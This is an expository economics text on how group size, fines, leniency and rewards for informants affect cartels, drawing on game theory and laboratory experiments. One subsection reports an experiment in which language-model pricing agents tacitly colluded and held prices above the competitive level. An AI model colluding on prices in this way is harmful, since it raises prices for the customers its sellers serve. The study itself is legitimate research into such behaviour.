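David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that failing to do his part would mean "the abandoning of the whole project". He thought a thousand people could not, because they would struggle to agree on a plan and each would try to leave the work to the others. The example with a single yes-or-no signal shows that a thousand people could do it if they had already agreed on a plan, never made mistakes and always noticed when one of them failed to work. When people make mistakes, Hume is right about collective punishment, and Sugaya and Wolitzky present their theorem as a formal version of his intuition. The theorem does not apply to a group that can fine the individual who failed to work.

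The economist Mancur Olson reached a similar view in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, each member gets only a small share of the common benefit and nobody notices one missing contribution, so members will contribute only if they face separate rewards or penalties. Quebec's fines are such penalties, and Olson's account fits the federation well.

Game theorists later proved that cooperation can fail because a group is large, even when the players meet forever. Edward Green showed in 1980 that, as a group grows and δ stays fixed, play approaches what people would do in a single round. His proof covered only trigger strategies, and it required the public signal to change smoothly with the mix of actions in the group, so that one person out of many could hardly affect the signal.

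Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, generalised this result with a condition from computer science called differential privacy. A signal satisfies it if one player's change of action can alter the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small amount γ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no player in equilibrium ever passes up a gain in the current round of more than

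δ/(1−δ) × (ε + γ).

A defection can lower the defector's expected future payoffs only if it changes what the others see. At δ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99, so players will never resist a temptation of 0.1 if ε + γ is below about 0.001. Pai and colleagues argue that ε and γ become small in large groups when players see only a noisy total or average, because each player then has so little effect on the signal that the folk theorem loses its force.

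This is consistent with the folk theorem of Sugaya and Wolitzky because the two papers make different assumptions about what players can see. Differential privacy assumes that the signal nearly hides each individual. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume only that individuals sometimes err, and they allow the signal to be as detailed as the group can make it. In Quebec, a grading report with a producer's number on it identifies the producer, so it is far from differentially private and the anti-folk theorem does not apply.

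The papers also treat patience differently. Most earlier theorems fix δ and let the group grow without limit, so even a very patient group eventually becomes too large to cooperate. When δ and N vary together, the older proof methods show that cooperation fails if (1−δ)²N is large compared with the amount of information. For 7,000 players at δ = 0.99, that quantity is only 0.7, which gives no reason to expect failure. Sugaya and Wolitzky limit players' incentives over the whole game instead of round by round, so the corresponding quantity in their theorem is (1−δ)N, which is 70.

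But their limit applies to the average player, and a few players may have much stronger incentives. They give the example of one seller, who can supply high or low quality, and any number of buyers. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, so a public signal about the seller's quality can keep the seller honest however many buyers there are, provided that δ is at least about 0.51 when the seller errs 1 percent of the time. Cooperation in a large group is hard to sustain when many members are tempted and someone has to watch each of them, as in Quebec, where any of the 7,000 businesses might sell a few barrels on the side.

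## A price-fixing cartel of n firms and a reward for the first to report

Good monitoring lets thousands of syrup producers keep to their quotas. But a secret price-fixing cartel gets harder to sustain as more firms join, even if each firm sees everything the others do, because the same limited profit is split among more of them.

### Dividing a fixed profit

Suppose n firms sell the same product at the same cost, and customers buy from whichever firm is cheapest. If the firms compete, they undercut one another until the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit. If they all charge what a monopolist would, they earn Π a round together, or Π/n each. A firm that charges slightly less than the agreed price takes all the customers and earns almost the whole of Π. Under grim trigger, the others then compete for ever, so the cheat earns nothing in later rounds. A loyal firm earns Π/n in this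 round and every later one, which is worth Π/(n(1−δ)) today. The cartel therefore holds when

Π/(n(1−δ)) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The critical δ is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. With two firms and Π = 10, the payoffs are 10, 5 and 0, as in Rasmusen's prisoner's dilemma.

A larger n therefore shrinks each firm's stake and raises its gain from undercutting. If Π is 100 and δ is 0.99, going from two firms to ten cuts the stake from 4,950 to 990 and raises the gain from 50 to 90. With a hundred firms, both are 99, so the cartel only just holds, and one more firm would break it.

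### The reward that breaks the cartel

Now suppose that a competition authority pays a reward R to the first firm that reports the cartel. For the moment there are no fines, and a report ends the cartel for good. A firm that is about to report has no reason to keep to the agreed price, so it undercuts the others in the same round and collects Π + R. It gains by doing so when

R > Π/(n(1−δ)) − Π.

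*The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005) derives a more general version of this threshold for two firms. With Π = 100 and δ = 0.99, the threshold is 4,900 for two firms, 2,400 for four, 900 for ten and 0 for a hundred. The threshold is again much lower for less patient firms: with δ = 0.9, either of two firms would report for any reward over 400.

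A firm that cannot undercut, perhaps because it has already signed its sales contracts for the round, will report only if the reward covers its whole stake. This raises the minimum reward only slightly for two firms, from 4,900 to 4,950, but for a hundred firms it rises from 0 to 99.

All this assumes that members have something to report. Aubert and colleagues argue that they usually do, because colluders have to talk and talking leaves traces. The European Commission convicted a group of Austrian banks in 2002 after investigators found hundreds of notes and memos about restricting competition, some of which mentioned the need to destroy the evidence.

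### Fines and immunity

Most competition authorities fine cartels, and many cancel the fine of the first member to report, a policy called leniency. Suppose that each convicted firm pays a fine F, and that the authority finds the evidence on its own with probability ρ in each round. A conviction does not stop the firms from starting again, so each member loses ρF a round on average. If the first firm to report pays no fine and also collects R, the threshold becomes

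(Π/n − ρF)/(1−δ) − Π.

With fines of 500 and a 1 percent chance of detection, the reward threshold falls to 4,400 for two firms, 1,900 for four and 400 for ten. A cartel of 17 or more firms collapses even without a reward.

Immunity contributes little to that collapse. A firm that undercuts without reporting expects to pay 5 in fines that round, which immunity would save it. In this example, at most 16 firms can collude, with or without immunity. Aubert and colleagues prove for two firms that immunity alone can break only cartels that were already close to breaking.

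Immunity can also deter cartels by saving the authority money. *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) models an authority that divides a fixed budget between finding cartels and proving its cases. Firms already under investigation can confess in return for a lower fine. This encourages collusion, because members expect to pay less if they are caught. But confessions also make cases cheaper to prove, and the authority can spend the savings on finding more cartels. Motta and Polo find that the savings tend to matter more than the lower fines. They also conclude that an authority with enough money to deter cartels through inspections and full fines should offer no leniency.

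In their model, no firm reports before an investigation begins. Spagnolo's survey of this research, *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, attributes this result to the assumption that the authority cannot convict a firm that has undercut its cartel, and that such a firm cannot report its former partners. A firm that undercuts the cartel therefore has no fine to avoid and cannot collect a reward for reporting.

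Without that assumption, leniency can also break cartels that nobody suspects, partly by saving the cheat a fine. Some cartels punish a cheat by starting a price war with prices below cost, which members accept because they expect to collude again afterwards. If the authority punishes repeat offenders more heavily, a report makes that later collusion less attractive, so the threatened price war has to be milder. Leniency also raises the break-even belief, because a cheat's evidence can expose a loyal firm to a fine. Spagnolo argues similarly that an authority without a leniency policy should promise not to fine firms that have already broken with their cartels, since the prospect of a fine makes cheating less profitable.

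Taken literally, most of these models predict that nobody will ever report, because firms that foresee a report never start colluding. Reports happen when something changes after the cartel has formed. If one member of a four-firm cartel runs short of cash and its δ drops from 0.99 to 0.95, the smallest reward it would accept falls from 2,400 to 400.

### Paying the reporter from the others' fines

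An authority may not have 4,900 to spend on one report. Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera* (2004) proposes paying the first firm that reports out of the other firms' fines. If the reporter pays nothing and each of the others pays F, the fines total (n−1)F. The table again uses Π = 100 and δ = 0.99, and assumes that the authority never finds a cartel by itself.

| Firms | Reward threshold | Pot if each fine is 500 | Fine per firm at which the pot equals the threshold |
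|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,900 | 500 | 4,900 |
| 3 | 3,233 | 1,000 | 1,617 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 1,500 | 800 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 475 |
| 10 | 900 | 4,500 | 100 |

With fines of 500, the pot first exceeds the threshold at five firms. A larger cartel is easier for the authority to break because each member has less to lose by reporting and more members' fines go to the reporter. The fine needed therefore falls from 4,900 with two firms to 100 with ten, much faster than the threshold falls.

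Spagnolo points out that a reward paid from fines can deter cartels without inspections, because the members themselves supply the evidence. By contrast, Gary Becker's analysis of crime and punishment (1968) implies that an ordinary fine, however large, deters nobody if the chance of detection is zero. Under the reward scheme, if the fines are high enough, firms foresee that one of them would report, so no cartel forms and the authority never has to pay.

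#### Taking turns to report

The reward has to be smaller than the total fines the other members pay. If the two were equal, the firms could keep colluding and take turns reporting, one firm each round, and the group would lose nothing because the reporter would collect what the others paid. If the reward were larger, Spagnolo warns in his survey, people would start real or fake cartels just to report them and share the difference.

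However, a reward just below the pot can break silent collusion and still make another kind of collusion profitable. With five firms and fines of 500, a reward of 1,950 is above the threshold of 1,900 and below the pot of 2,000. In each round, the members can choose one firm by lot to report. The other four pay 2,000 in total and the reporter gets 1,950, so the group keeps 50 of its monopoly profit of 100.

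Chen and Rey (2012), in *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, work out the best compromise for two firms. They look for the payment that deters cartels in as many industries as possible, given that firms may either collude silently or collude and report in every round. As a fraction of the other firm's fine, the best reward is

(1−ρ)/(1 − δ/2) − 1.

At δ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of detection, this comes to 96 percent of the other firm's fine. At δ = 0.8 and a 10 percent chance, it is 50 percent. At δ = 0.8 and a 40 percent chance, it is zero, so the reporting firm gets only immunity.

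Chen and Rey's reasoning extends to larger cartels. To make taking turns unattractive, the reward must be smaller than the pot by about what the cartel earns in a round. With five firms, only rewards between 1,900 and about 1,904 would prevent both kinds of collusion. With six, the range widens to between 1,567 and about 2,405. Like their model, this calculation assumes that a cheat cannot report to the authority before the member whose turn it is. Otherwise, taking turns would be harder to sustain, because a cheat could collect the whole reward.

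Aubert and colleagues think no real cartel would take turns reporting, because executives who risk prison would not volunteer to confess in rotation and an authority would notice if the same industry kept collecting rewards. Chen and Rey agree that an authority can safely pay more if it watches an exposed industry closely and so stops it from colluding for a while. But in one laboratory experiment, players reported their own cartels in most rounds when the leniency was generous enough.

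Chen and Rey show that refusing leniency to repeat offenders can backfire. The members can collude and report once, pay the fines, and then collude again, knowing that none of them will ever gain by reporting. In their model, this makes the leniency programme useless unless the authority can stop exposed cartels from re-forming. Limiting leniency to the first firm that reports does help. If every member who confessed got the same discount, taking turns to report would cost the cartel even less, and the best policy would be to offer no leniency.

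### When leniency holds a cartel together

Leniency can also give colluders a way to punish one another. *Self-Defeating Antitrust Laws* (Spagnolo, 2000) argues that leniency that only cancels fines can make collusion possible even among firms that meet only once.

Suppose two firms bid for two public contracts and agree to take one each, for a profit of 50 apiece. They will never meet again, so grim trigger cannot deter cheating, and either could gain about 50 more by bidding slightly less for both. The victim could threaten to report the cheat, but without leniency the victim would also be fined, say 500, so the threat is not credible. With immunity for the first to report, the victim can report without paying a fine, and the cheat would pay 500 for a gain of 50. Both firms therefore keep to the agreement.

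The cheat might try to report first, but according to Spagnolo's survey, procurement rules in the United States and the European Union require a rigged auction to be run again, so the cheat would lose everything it had gained. The mechanism is weaker in ordinary markets with many small buyers, where a cheat can take only some of the others' sales and leave them enough profit that they prefer not to report.

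A large enough cash reward stops colluders from using the threat of reporting to enforce their agreement, because members will report whether or not the others have complied. Leniency is therefore most likely to help colluders when it is moderate, enough to make the threat believable but too little to make members report when the others have complied.

### Rewards for employees

A firm that colludes has to let some of its employees know. Aubert and colleagues suggest rewarding any employee who reports the employer, and find that this can be far cheaper than rewarding firms.

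Suppose two firms each earn 50 a round, and five managers in each know about the cartel. If an employee can collect a reward of B for reporting, the firm must pay each of the five B to stay silent, even if the authority would pay only the first to come forward. Suppose also that managers stay for one round and leave without evidence. Matching a reward of 10 would then cost each firm 50 a round, its entire profit. If firms that report also get immunity, any employee reward above 9.8 is enough to break the cartel, whereas a reward paid to a firm would have to exceed 4,900.

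That figure depends on how quickly the managers move on. If they stay for good, the firm can spread the payments out by giving each manager 1 percent of B in each round at a δ of 0.99. The reward must then exceed 980, which is 4,900 divided by five. The number of people who know the secret matters in the same way as the number of firms that share the profit. Any reward above 98 would break a cartel of two firms with fifty informed managers each, even if the managers never leave.

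Immunity for firms matters much more in this setting. Without it, a firm that undercuts the cartel still has to pay its managers to keep quiet, so the reward raises costs for cheating firms as well as loyal ones. If the managers never leave, the two costs are equal, and the reward does not make cheating more attractive. With immunity, a firm that cheats reports first and owes its managers nothing.

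Aubert and colleagues also consider how firms would adapt. They might keep informed staff longer than is efficient, tell fewer people, or invest more to look like competitors. They might also stop sharing harmless information for fear that an employee will report it as collusion. A fine for false reports can prevent this, provided that the authority's chance of mistaking harmless cooperation for collusion and its chance of mistaking collusion for harmless cooperation add up to less than 100 percent.

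An employee could also threaten an innocent employer with a false report. Felli and Hortala-Vallve (2015) study this danger in *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing*, using a small hierarchy where a supervisor can threaten a worker. They find that letting the worker report the threat removes the danger. Real employees need more than the model's B, because reporting can also harm them. Spagnolo's survey cites Alford's finding that about half of all whistleblowers lose their jobs.

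### When more firms have more to lose

The rule 1 − 1/n assumes that firms make no profit once they stop colluding, however few they are. In a preliminary draft, *On Collusion and the Number of Firms*, Coleff and Rubbini (2025) ask what happens when a few competing firms still make some profit. Their main example is the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total.

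Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. Two firms earn 16 each a round if they compete and 18 if they collude. Eleven firms earn 1 each if they compete and 3.27 if they collude. Profit per firm falls in both cases as the number of firms grows, but it falls faster under competition, so collusion raises each firm's profit by 12.5 percent with two firms and 227 percent with eleven. The absolute gain per firm rises from 2 with two firms to 3.24 with four, then declines towards zero.

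Coleff and Rubbini report both measures without choosing between them. The measure in money is the relevant one for a decision about reporting, because a reward has to make up for what the reporter loses. The table gives the reward thresholds for a monopoly profit of 36 a round, a δ of 0.99 and no fines. In the Cournot market, a firm that reports still earns the competitive profit afterwards.

| Firms | Threshold when the cheapest firm takes all customers | Threshold in the Cournot market |
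|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,764 | 196 |
| 3 | 1,164 | 293 |
| 4 | 864 | 316 |
| 5 | 684 | 311 |
| 10 | 324 | 231 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 |

In the Cournot market, a cartel of four firms is the hardest to break, and a cartel of two is easier to break than a cartel of ten. Two firms earn 18 each when they collude and 16 each when they stop, so they lose little if the cartel ends. The reward needed to break the cartel rises with the number of firms up to four, then falls.

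The patience required still rises with the number of firms. To hold the full monopoly price, Cournot firms need a δ of 0.53 if there are two of them, 0.75 if there are ten and 0.96 if there are a hundred. Coleff and Rubbini argue that this test is misleading, because less patient firms can still profit from a milder agreement. When the firm with the lowest price takes all customers, even a milder agreement fails if δ is below 1 − 1/n, and the cartel gets nothing.

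They find the same hump in two other models. When firms set prices for products that are not perfect substitutes, the gain in money usually peaks at three firms or fewer. When firms don't know one another's costs, it peaks at five or six. They treat the textbook market, with identical products and known, equal costs, as a special case. Their models leave out legal risk and the difficulty of coordinating and watching members, which they acknowledge presumably grow with the size of the cartel. They therefore show that larger groups can have more reason to collude, but not that larger groups collude more often.

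Even in the Cournot market, a larger cartel is easier to break if the other firms' fines fund the reward. The fine per firm needed to fund the threshold reward falls from 196 with two firms to 105 with four and 78 with five, because the number of firms paying fines grows faster than the threshold.

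## Laboratory markets with more sellers and with paid reporting

In the Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce, collusion is worth most to each firm when there are four firms. Yet four sellers in a laboratory almost never collude unless they can talk. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler reported this in 2004 in *Two are few and four are many*, an experiment on Cournot markets with two to five sellers. In some markets with two sellers, the sellers held output down and kept the price high, but this never happened with four or five. Those larger groups typically produced at least as much as theory predicts for competing firms, and in some of them output came close to the level at which the price only covers costs.

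### Two sellers and four

Later experiments mostly agree. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several of them. In one, sellers who could not communicate colluded more as their number fell from six to four and from four to two. The difference between two and three sellers is less certain, because another experiment found more collusion with two than with three, but not significantly more among the managers who took part.

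In long experiments, two sellers learned to collude but four did not. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, let sellers see one another's output and profits without telling them how the market worked. The markets became highly competitive within 50 rounds, but output began to fall after about 100 rounds and eventually reached collusive levels. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth got the same result with two sellers over 1,200 rounds. None of their four-seller markets became permanently collusive, and average output always stayed above the competitive level.

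Adding a seller to these markets changes several things at once, so we cannot tell from them why the number of sellers matters. Each seller's profit shrinks, cheating becomes more tempting relative to what a seller stands to lose, and there are more people who might cheat.

In other games, adding players makes cooperation more valuable. In a public-good game, each player decides how much to put into a common fund, which pays every member a fixed return on each unit contributed, say 0.4. If everyone contributes one unit, each member receives 1.6 in a group of four and 3.2 in a group of eight. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, cite an experiment in which groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return was low, and less when it was high. In another experiment, with 1,110 participants in groups of 10, 40 and 100, larger groups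 contributed more.

### Adding players without changing the stake

Martínez-Martínez and Normann designed a game in which the payoffs stay the same as the number of players changes. Everybody earns 14 if all cooperate and 10 if all defect. A lone defector earns 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Between these extremes, a player's payoff depends on the fraction of the others who cooperate. The critical δ is therefore 1/2 for a group of any size.

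Students played 21 matches in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each match ended at random after 60 seconds on average. Cooperation averaged 57.2 percent in pairs and fell steadily with group size, to 13.2 percent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate with practice, and their cooperation rates were 29 and 45 percentage points higher, respectively, in the last seven matches than in the first seven. Larger groups did not learn to cooperate, and their cooperation almost disappeared within the first minute of a match.

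Since the stake and the temptation are the same at every size, what remains is the fear that one of the others will defect. The break-even belief measures this fear. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 10, 0 and −5, extended to N players in the same way. Cooperating costs 5 in the current round whatever the others do. It brings 5 in every later round only if all the other N − 1 players also use grim trigger. If each of them does so with probability p, independently, cooperating breaks even when

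p^(N−1) × 5δ/(1−δ) = 5, or p = ((1−δ)/δ)^(1/(N−1)).

The table gives the confidence that a player needs in each of the others.

| Players | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 4 | 69% | 48% | 22% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The critical δ is 1/2 in every row. A hundred very patient players can sustain cooperation once they all expect it, but a player who is only 90 percent sure of each other player's cooperation should not start cooperating.

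The formula predicts the direction of the results better than their size. If each second of the experiment counts as a round, a player needed to be 2 percent confident in a single partner, or 60 percent confident in each of eight partners. Pairs should therefore have cooperated almost always, but they did so only a little more than half the time. Two other versions of the game support the idea that fear matters. Cooperation fell by about 9 points when a lone cooperator earned 2 instead of 6, although the critical δ stayed at 1/2. It fell by about 12 points when a lone defector earned 22 instead of 18.

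In a separate set of sessions, Martínez-Martínez and Normann gave players a slider for choosing any level of cooperation between none and full. Cooperation was much lower than when players could choose only none or full. The slider could have helped cautious players by letting them cooperate a little at first and build up from there, but too few players were willing to raise their level first.

### Testing the break-even belief

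In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) tested the break-even belief directly with groups of two, four and ten players. After each round, the match continued with probability 3/4. Each player earned $20 if everybody cooperated and $11 if everybody defected. In the "high-temptation" game, a lone defector earned $29, and a player who cooperated while anybody else defected earned $2. In the "low-temptation" game, these amounts were $21 and $10.

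The researchers chose the games so that four players with low temptation had the same break-even belief as two players with high temptation, and ten players with low temptation had the same break-even belief as four with high temptation. The table shows cooperation in the last five of 20 matches.

| Temptation | Players | Break-even belief | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
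| High | 2 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| High | 4 | 69% | 4% | 1% |
| Low | 4 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| Low | 10 | 69% | 36% | 19% |

Later-round cooperation was nearly the same in the two games with a break-even belief of 33 percent. In the first round, players cooperated more when the temptation was low, probably because trying it cost them only $1. In groups of ten, more than a third of players tried cooperating, but no group had all ten cooperating at once. Groups of four with high temptation had the worst result, with all four cooperating in only one of 1,145 rounds.

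Boczoń and colleagues also considered a rival theory, in which players expect the others to be either all cooperative or all uncooperative, so the number of players makes no difference. The estimated weight on this theory was 9 percent in the first round and 3 percent in later rounds. Players therefore seem to treat each of the others as a separate risk.

In other sessions, group size changed halfway through without warning. When groups shrank from four to two, first-round cooperation immediately jumped from 18 to 60 percent. When groups grew from two to four, it stayed high at first and fell to 17 percent only by the last match. A small cartel that takes on new members may similarly keep cooperating for a while because of the trust it had before.

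A member's fear that others will defect also reduces the reward that an outsider must pay. Suppose the stake is 495, one defection ends the collusion, and a member thinks each of the others will keep colluding with probability 0.9. The expected stake is about 446 with one partner but only about 192 with nine, because the chance that all nine keep colluding is 39 percent. If the member is 99 percent sure of each partner, the expected stake with nine partners is still 452. A large group should therefore be easiest to break when it is new, before its members have learned to trust one another.

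### Groups that talk

Members of most real cartels can tell one another what they intend. In a further treatment, Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four in the high-temptation game exchange free-form messages before each of the last ten matches. First-round cooperation rose from almost nothing to nearly 99 percent, and cooperation in later rounds reached about 81 percent. When they lowered the probability of another round to 1/2, which makes δ equal to its critical value, cooperation with messages was only 30 percent in the first round and 4 percent in later rounds.

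Talking can therefore remove a seller's fear that the others will undercut, but it cannot make up for too small a stake in the cartel. Experiments in which sellers cannot communicate probably overstate how well a large number of sellers protects customers from a cartel whose members meet and make plans. But when cartel members talk, they also create evidence that one of them can report for a reward.

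In another treatment, everyone in a group of four got the benefit if at least two cooperated. These groups succeeded in 26 percent of rounds, compared with 36 percent for pairs in which both had to cooperate. Each player preferred to be one of the two who contributed nothing.

### Sellers run by language models

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had language models set prices. Their main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025. Each seller had instructions to maximise its discounted profits, usually with a δ of 0.95. It saw its own prices, sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and the other sellers' prices, but not the demand formula. The sellers could not send messages. Each setting had ten runs. A run ended after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if all prices had stayed within 5 percent of one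 another for 100 rounds.

The table compares the resulting prices with the competitive price and the price that maximises joint profit, both calculated from the demand formula. The last column shows how much more profit each seller makes per round than under competition, in cents per potential customer.

| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Competitive price | Joint-profit price | Extra profit |
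|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 10 |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 13 |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 7 |
| 5 | never | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 4 |

Competition among more sellers should lower the price, so each price is best compared with the competitive price for the same number of sellers. By that measure, markets with two, three, four and five sellers had prices 22, 46, 23 and 15 percent too high. Keppo and colleagues instead compare all four prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Their comparison gives 22, 36, 11 and 3 percent, which makes collusion appear almost to disappear with five sellers. For the five-seller market, the table gives the lowest price in the final round, so most of those sellers charged even more.

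The stake follows the extra profit, which was highest with three sellers. Coleff and Rubbini's calculations showed a similar rise and fall, also peaking at three sellers or fewer when firms set prices for imperfect substitutes. In the laboratory, the pattern also reflects how well the sellers coordinated. Three sellers reached the joint-profit price exactly, while four covered less than half the distance to it. An outsider paying for reports would need the largest reward for the group of three.

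Unequal patience weakened collusion but did not end it. When one seller had a δ of 0.95 and the other a δ of 0, the average price was $1.62, about 10 percent above the competitive price. Two sellers with a δ of 0 charged the competitive price. Grim trigger sustains collusion only if both sellers are patient, so the mixed pair should have competed too. In a typical run, the patient seller charged $1.65 and the impatient one $1.60. A seller who cared only about the current round would have charged about $1.55 against a rival at $1.65, so the impatient seller did not pursue its own profit as hard as its instructions required.

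Hiding one seller's prices from the other also lowered the average price, to 7 percent above the competitive level. This fits the theory of monitoring, since a seller who cannot see a price cut cannot punish it.

A smaller set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave more extreme prices, though two patient sellers again charged more than pairs with unequal patience or unequal access to data. The patient pair charged $2.31 on average, 57 percent above the competitive price and well above the $1.92 that would have earned them the most. They lost so many customers that each earned only about 7 percent more than under competition, compared with 47 percent for the DeepSeek pair. Sellers who set prices too high can therefore hurt their customers badly and still have little to lose when collusion ends. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion brought the price down to $1.04, just above the cost of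 $1.00. Keppo and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on the number of sellers with this model.

### What fines, immunity and rewards do

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008; final version 2012) reports the fullest experiment on paid reporting. Pairs of students set prices for products that were close but not perfect substitutes. Each earned 100 a round at the competitive price of 3 and 180 at the fully collusive price of 9. A player who broke a full collusive agreement by charging 7 earned 296, while the other earned 20. Before setting prices, the two could agree to open a window and discuss them, which counted as forming a cartel. After every round there was a fixed chance that each player would get a new partner.

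Bigoni and colleagues compared four legal regimes. In one, cartels were legal. In the other three, an authority found cartels at random and fined both members a fixed amount. Members could also report the cartel themselves. Without leniency, the reporter paid the fine too. Under leniency, the first to report paid nothing, and in the reward regime the reporter also received money from the other's fine. A player could report secretly while cutting the price, or wait until both prices were public.

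| Regime | Cartels | Average price | How players used reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines only | Fewer than when cartels were legal | Higher than when cartels were legal | To punish a cheat, at their own expense |
| Immunity for the first to report | Fewer still | Lower than with fines only, but not lower than when cartels were legal | Hardly ever to punish |
| Immunity and a reward | Some, mostly formed in order to report them | Competitive | In almost every cartel |

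Fines alone thus reduced the number of cartels but still made customers worse off, because the surviving cartels charged more. A betrayed player could report the cartel and make the player who had cheated pay a fine, which gave members a new way to discipline one another.

Immunity changed what happened after a member cheated and reported. The pair almost never formed a cartel again, and prices were especially low. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that players foresaw this, which would explain why the cartels that did form under leniency were more stable.

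At a δ of 0.9, full collusion is worth an extra 80 a round, so a member who expects a report to end it for good has a stake of 720. If the member expects the pair to resume colluding after five rounds of competition, the stake is only about 295. Cheating brings an extra 116 in the round of the report, so, leaving fines aside, the reward threshold is 604 in the first case and 179 in the second. Reports that destroy trust prevent later cartels, but they also raise the reward needed to prompt the first report.

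Bigoni and colleagues also tried excluding the ringleader from leniency, as American law does. The number of cartels did not change, but prices rose. They consider this result very preliminary, since excluding the ringleader from a cartel of two leaves only one member who can claim immunity.

### Why the experiments disagree

Two earlier experiments reached different conclusions about prices and rewards. Both used groups of three sellers with identical products, so the cheapest seller took all the customers. Jose Apesteguia, Martin Dufwenberg and Reinhard Selten (2007) had their sellers meet only once, while Jeroen Hinloopen and Adriaan Soetevent (2008) kept each group together throughout. The table follows Bigoni and colleagues' account of all three experiments.

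| | Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten | Hinloopen and Soetevent | Bigoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Meetings | One | Repeated, same group | Repeated, partner changes at random |
| Fine | 10 percent of revenue | Depends on profit in the last round | Fixed |
| When members can report | After seeing prices | After seeing prices | Before or after seeing prices |
| Cartels under leniency | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
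| Prices under leniency | Enforcement raised prices | Lower | Lower than with fines only |
| Cartels re-forming under leniency | Not applicable | No less often | Much less often |
| Effect of rewards | No further deterrence | Not tested | Competitive prices |

All three experiments found that leniency reduces the number of cartels. Differences in the fines may explain why they disagree about rewards. In the experiment of Apesteguia and colleagues, the reward was a share of the fines the other sellers paid. A seller who undercut the others took all their revenue, so they paid no fines and the cheat got no reward for reporting. With fixed fines, a cheat who reports collects both the profit from undercutting and the reward, which in theory should break a cartel. Apesteguia and colleagues suspected that rewards would work better in a repeated game.

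The timing of reports may explain the disagreement over whether cartels come back. If members can report only after prices are public, a cheater cannot be sure of reaching the authority before the victims do, so immunity gives the cheater little protection and mainly helps the victims retaliate. If a cheater can undercut and report in the same move, immunity makes cheating safer, and the betrayal is harder to forgive. Bigoni and colleagues regard the timing of reports as the most important difference between their design and earlier ones.

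The number of sellers also affects punishment. Bigoni and colleagues chose pairs partly because, in a group of three, a price war against a cheat also hurts the innocent third seller, which may make players reluctant to start one. Quebec's maple syrup federation avoids this problem by fining only the producer who broke the rules.

### Fines, fear and the size of the group

In a later experiment, reported in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) found that under leniency a high fine was the main deterrent to cartels. It had a strong effect even when the authority had no chance of finding a cartel by itself. Players' fear that their partner would report could explain this, since a player who trusted the partner completely would ignore the fine in that case.

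That fear should grow with the size of the group, because a single report exposes everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 10, 0 and −5 and a δ of 0.9, a fine of 40 on a betrayed partner raises the break-even belief for a pair from 11 to 53 percent. If a report brings the same fine on every loyal member of a larger group of N players, a player needs a 53 percent chance that all the others stay loyal. If each of them independently stays loyal with probability p, then p^(N−1) must be about 0.53.

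| Players | Confidence needed in each of the others, without a fine | With a fine of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 4 | 48% | 81% |
| 10 | 78% | 93% |

On this calculation, a fine of 40 affects pairs most, who would otherwise need little trust, while large groups already need a great deal. Yasuyo Hamaguchi, Toshiji Kawagoe and Aiko Shibata (2009) varied both group size and the leniency rules in the laboratory. But they placed every group in a cartel from the start, so their experiment measures how quickly leniency breaks up cartels, whereas the calculation is about whether players would join one.

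## Rewards for informants in competition law

In the laboratory, players earned rewards by reporting cartels they had formed themselves. Competition authorities instead mostly offer money to employees who know about a cartel but have no share in its profit, and offer leniency to the firms. These authorities include the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department.

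### What three authorities pay

The table compares their terms at the end of 2026. The British entries follow the CMA's guidance, *Rewards for information about cartels* (2014), except that the maximum reward has been higher since 2023. The American entries follow the Justice Department's guidance, *Whistleblower Rewards Program*. The Korean entries draw on Chambers' legal guide *Cartels 2025* (2025) and Shin & Kim's *공정위, 담합 등의 신고포상금 대폭 상향* (2026), a law firm's account of a reform that took effect in June 2026.

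| | South Korea | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may claim | The first person to supply essential evidence | People with inside information, but normally not those who took part | People who volunteer information that the government lacks |
| Reward | Up to 10 percent of the fines | Up to £250,000 | 15 to 30 percent of a criminal fine of at least $1 million |
| Earlier terms | At most 3 billion won | At most £100,000 | No programme before July 2025 |
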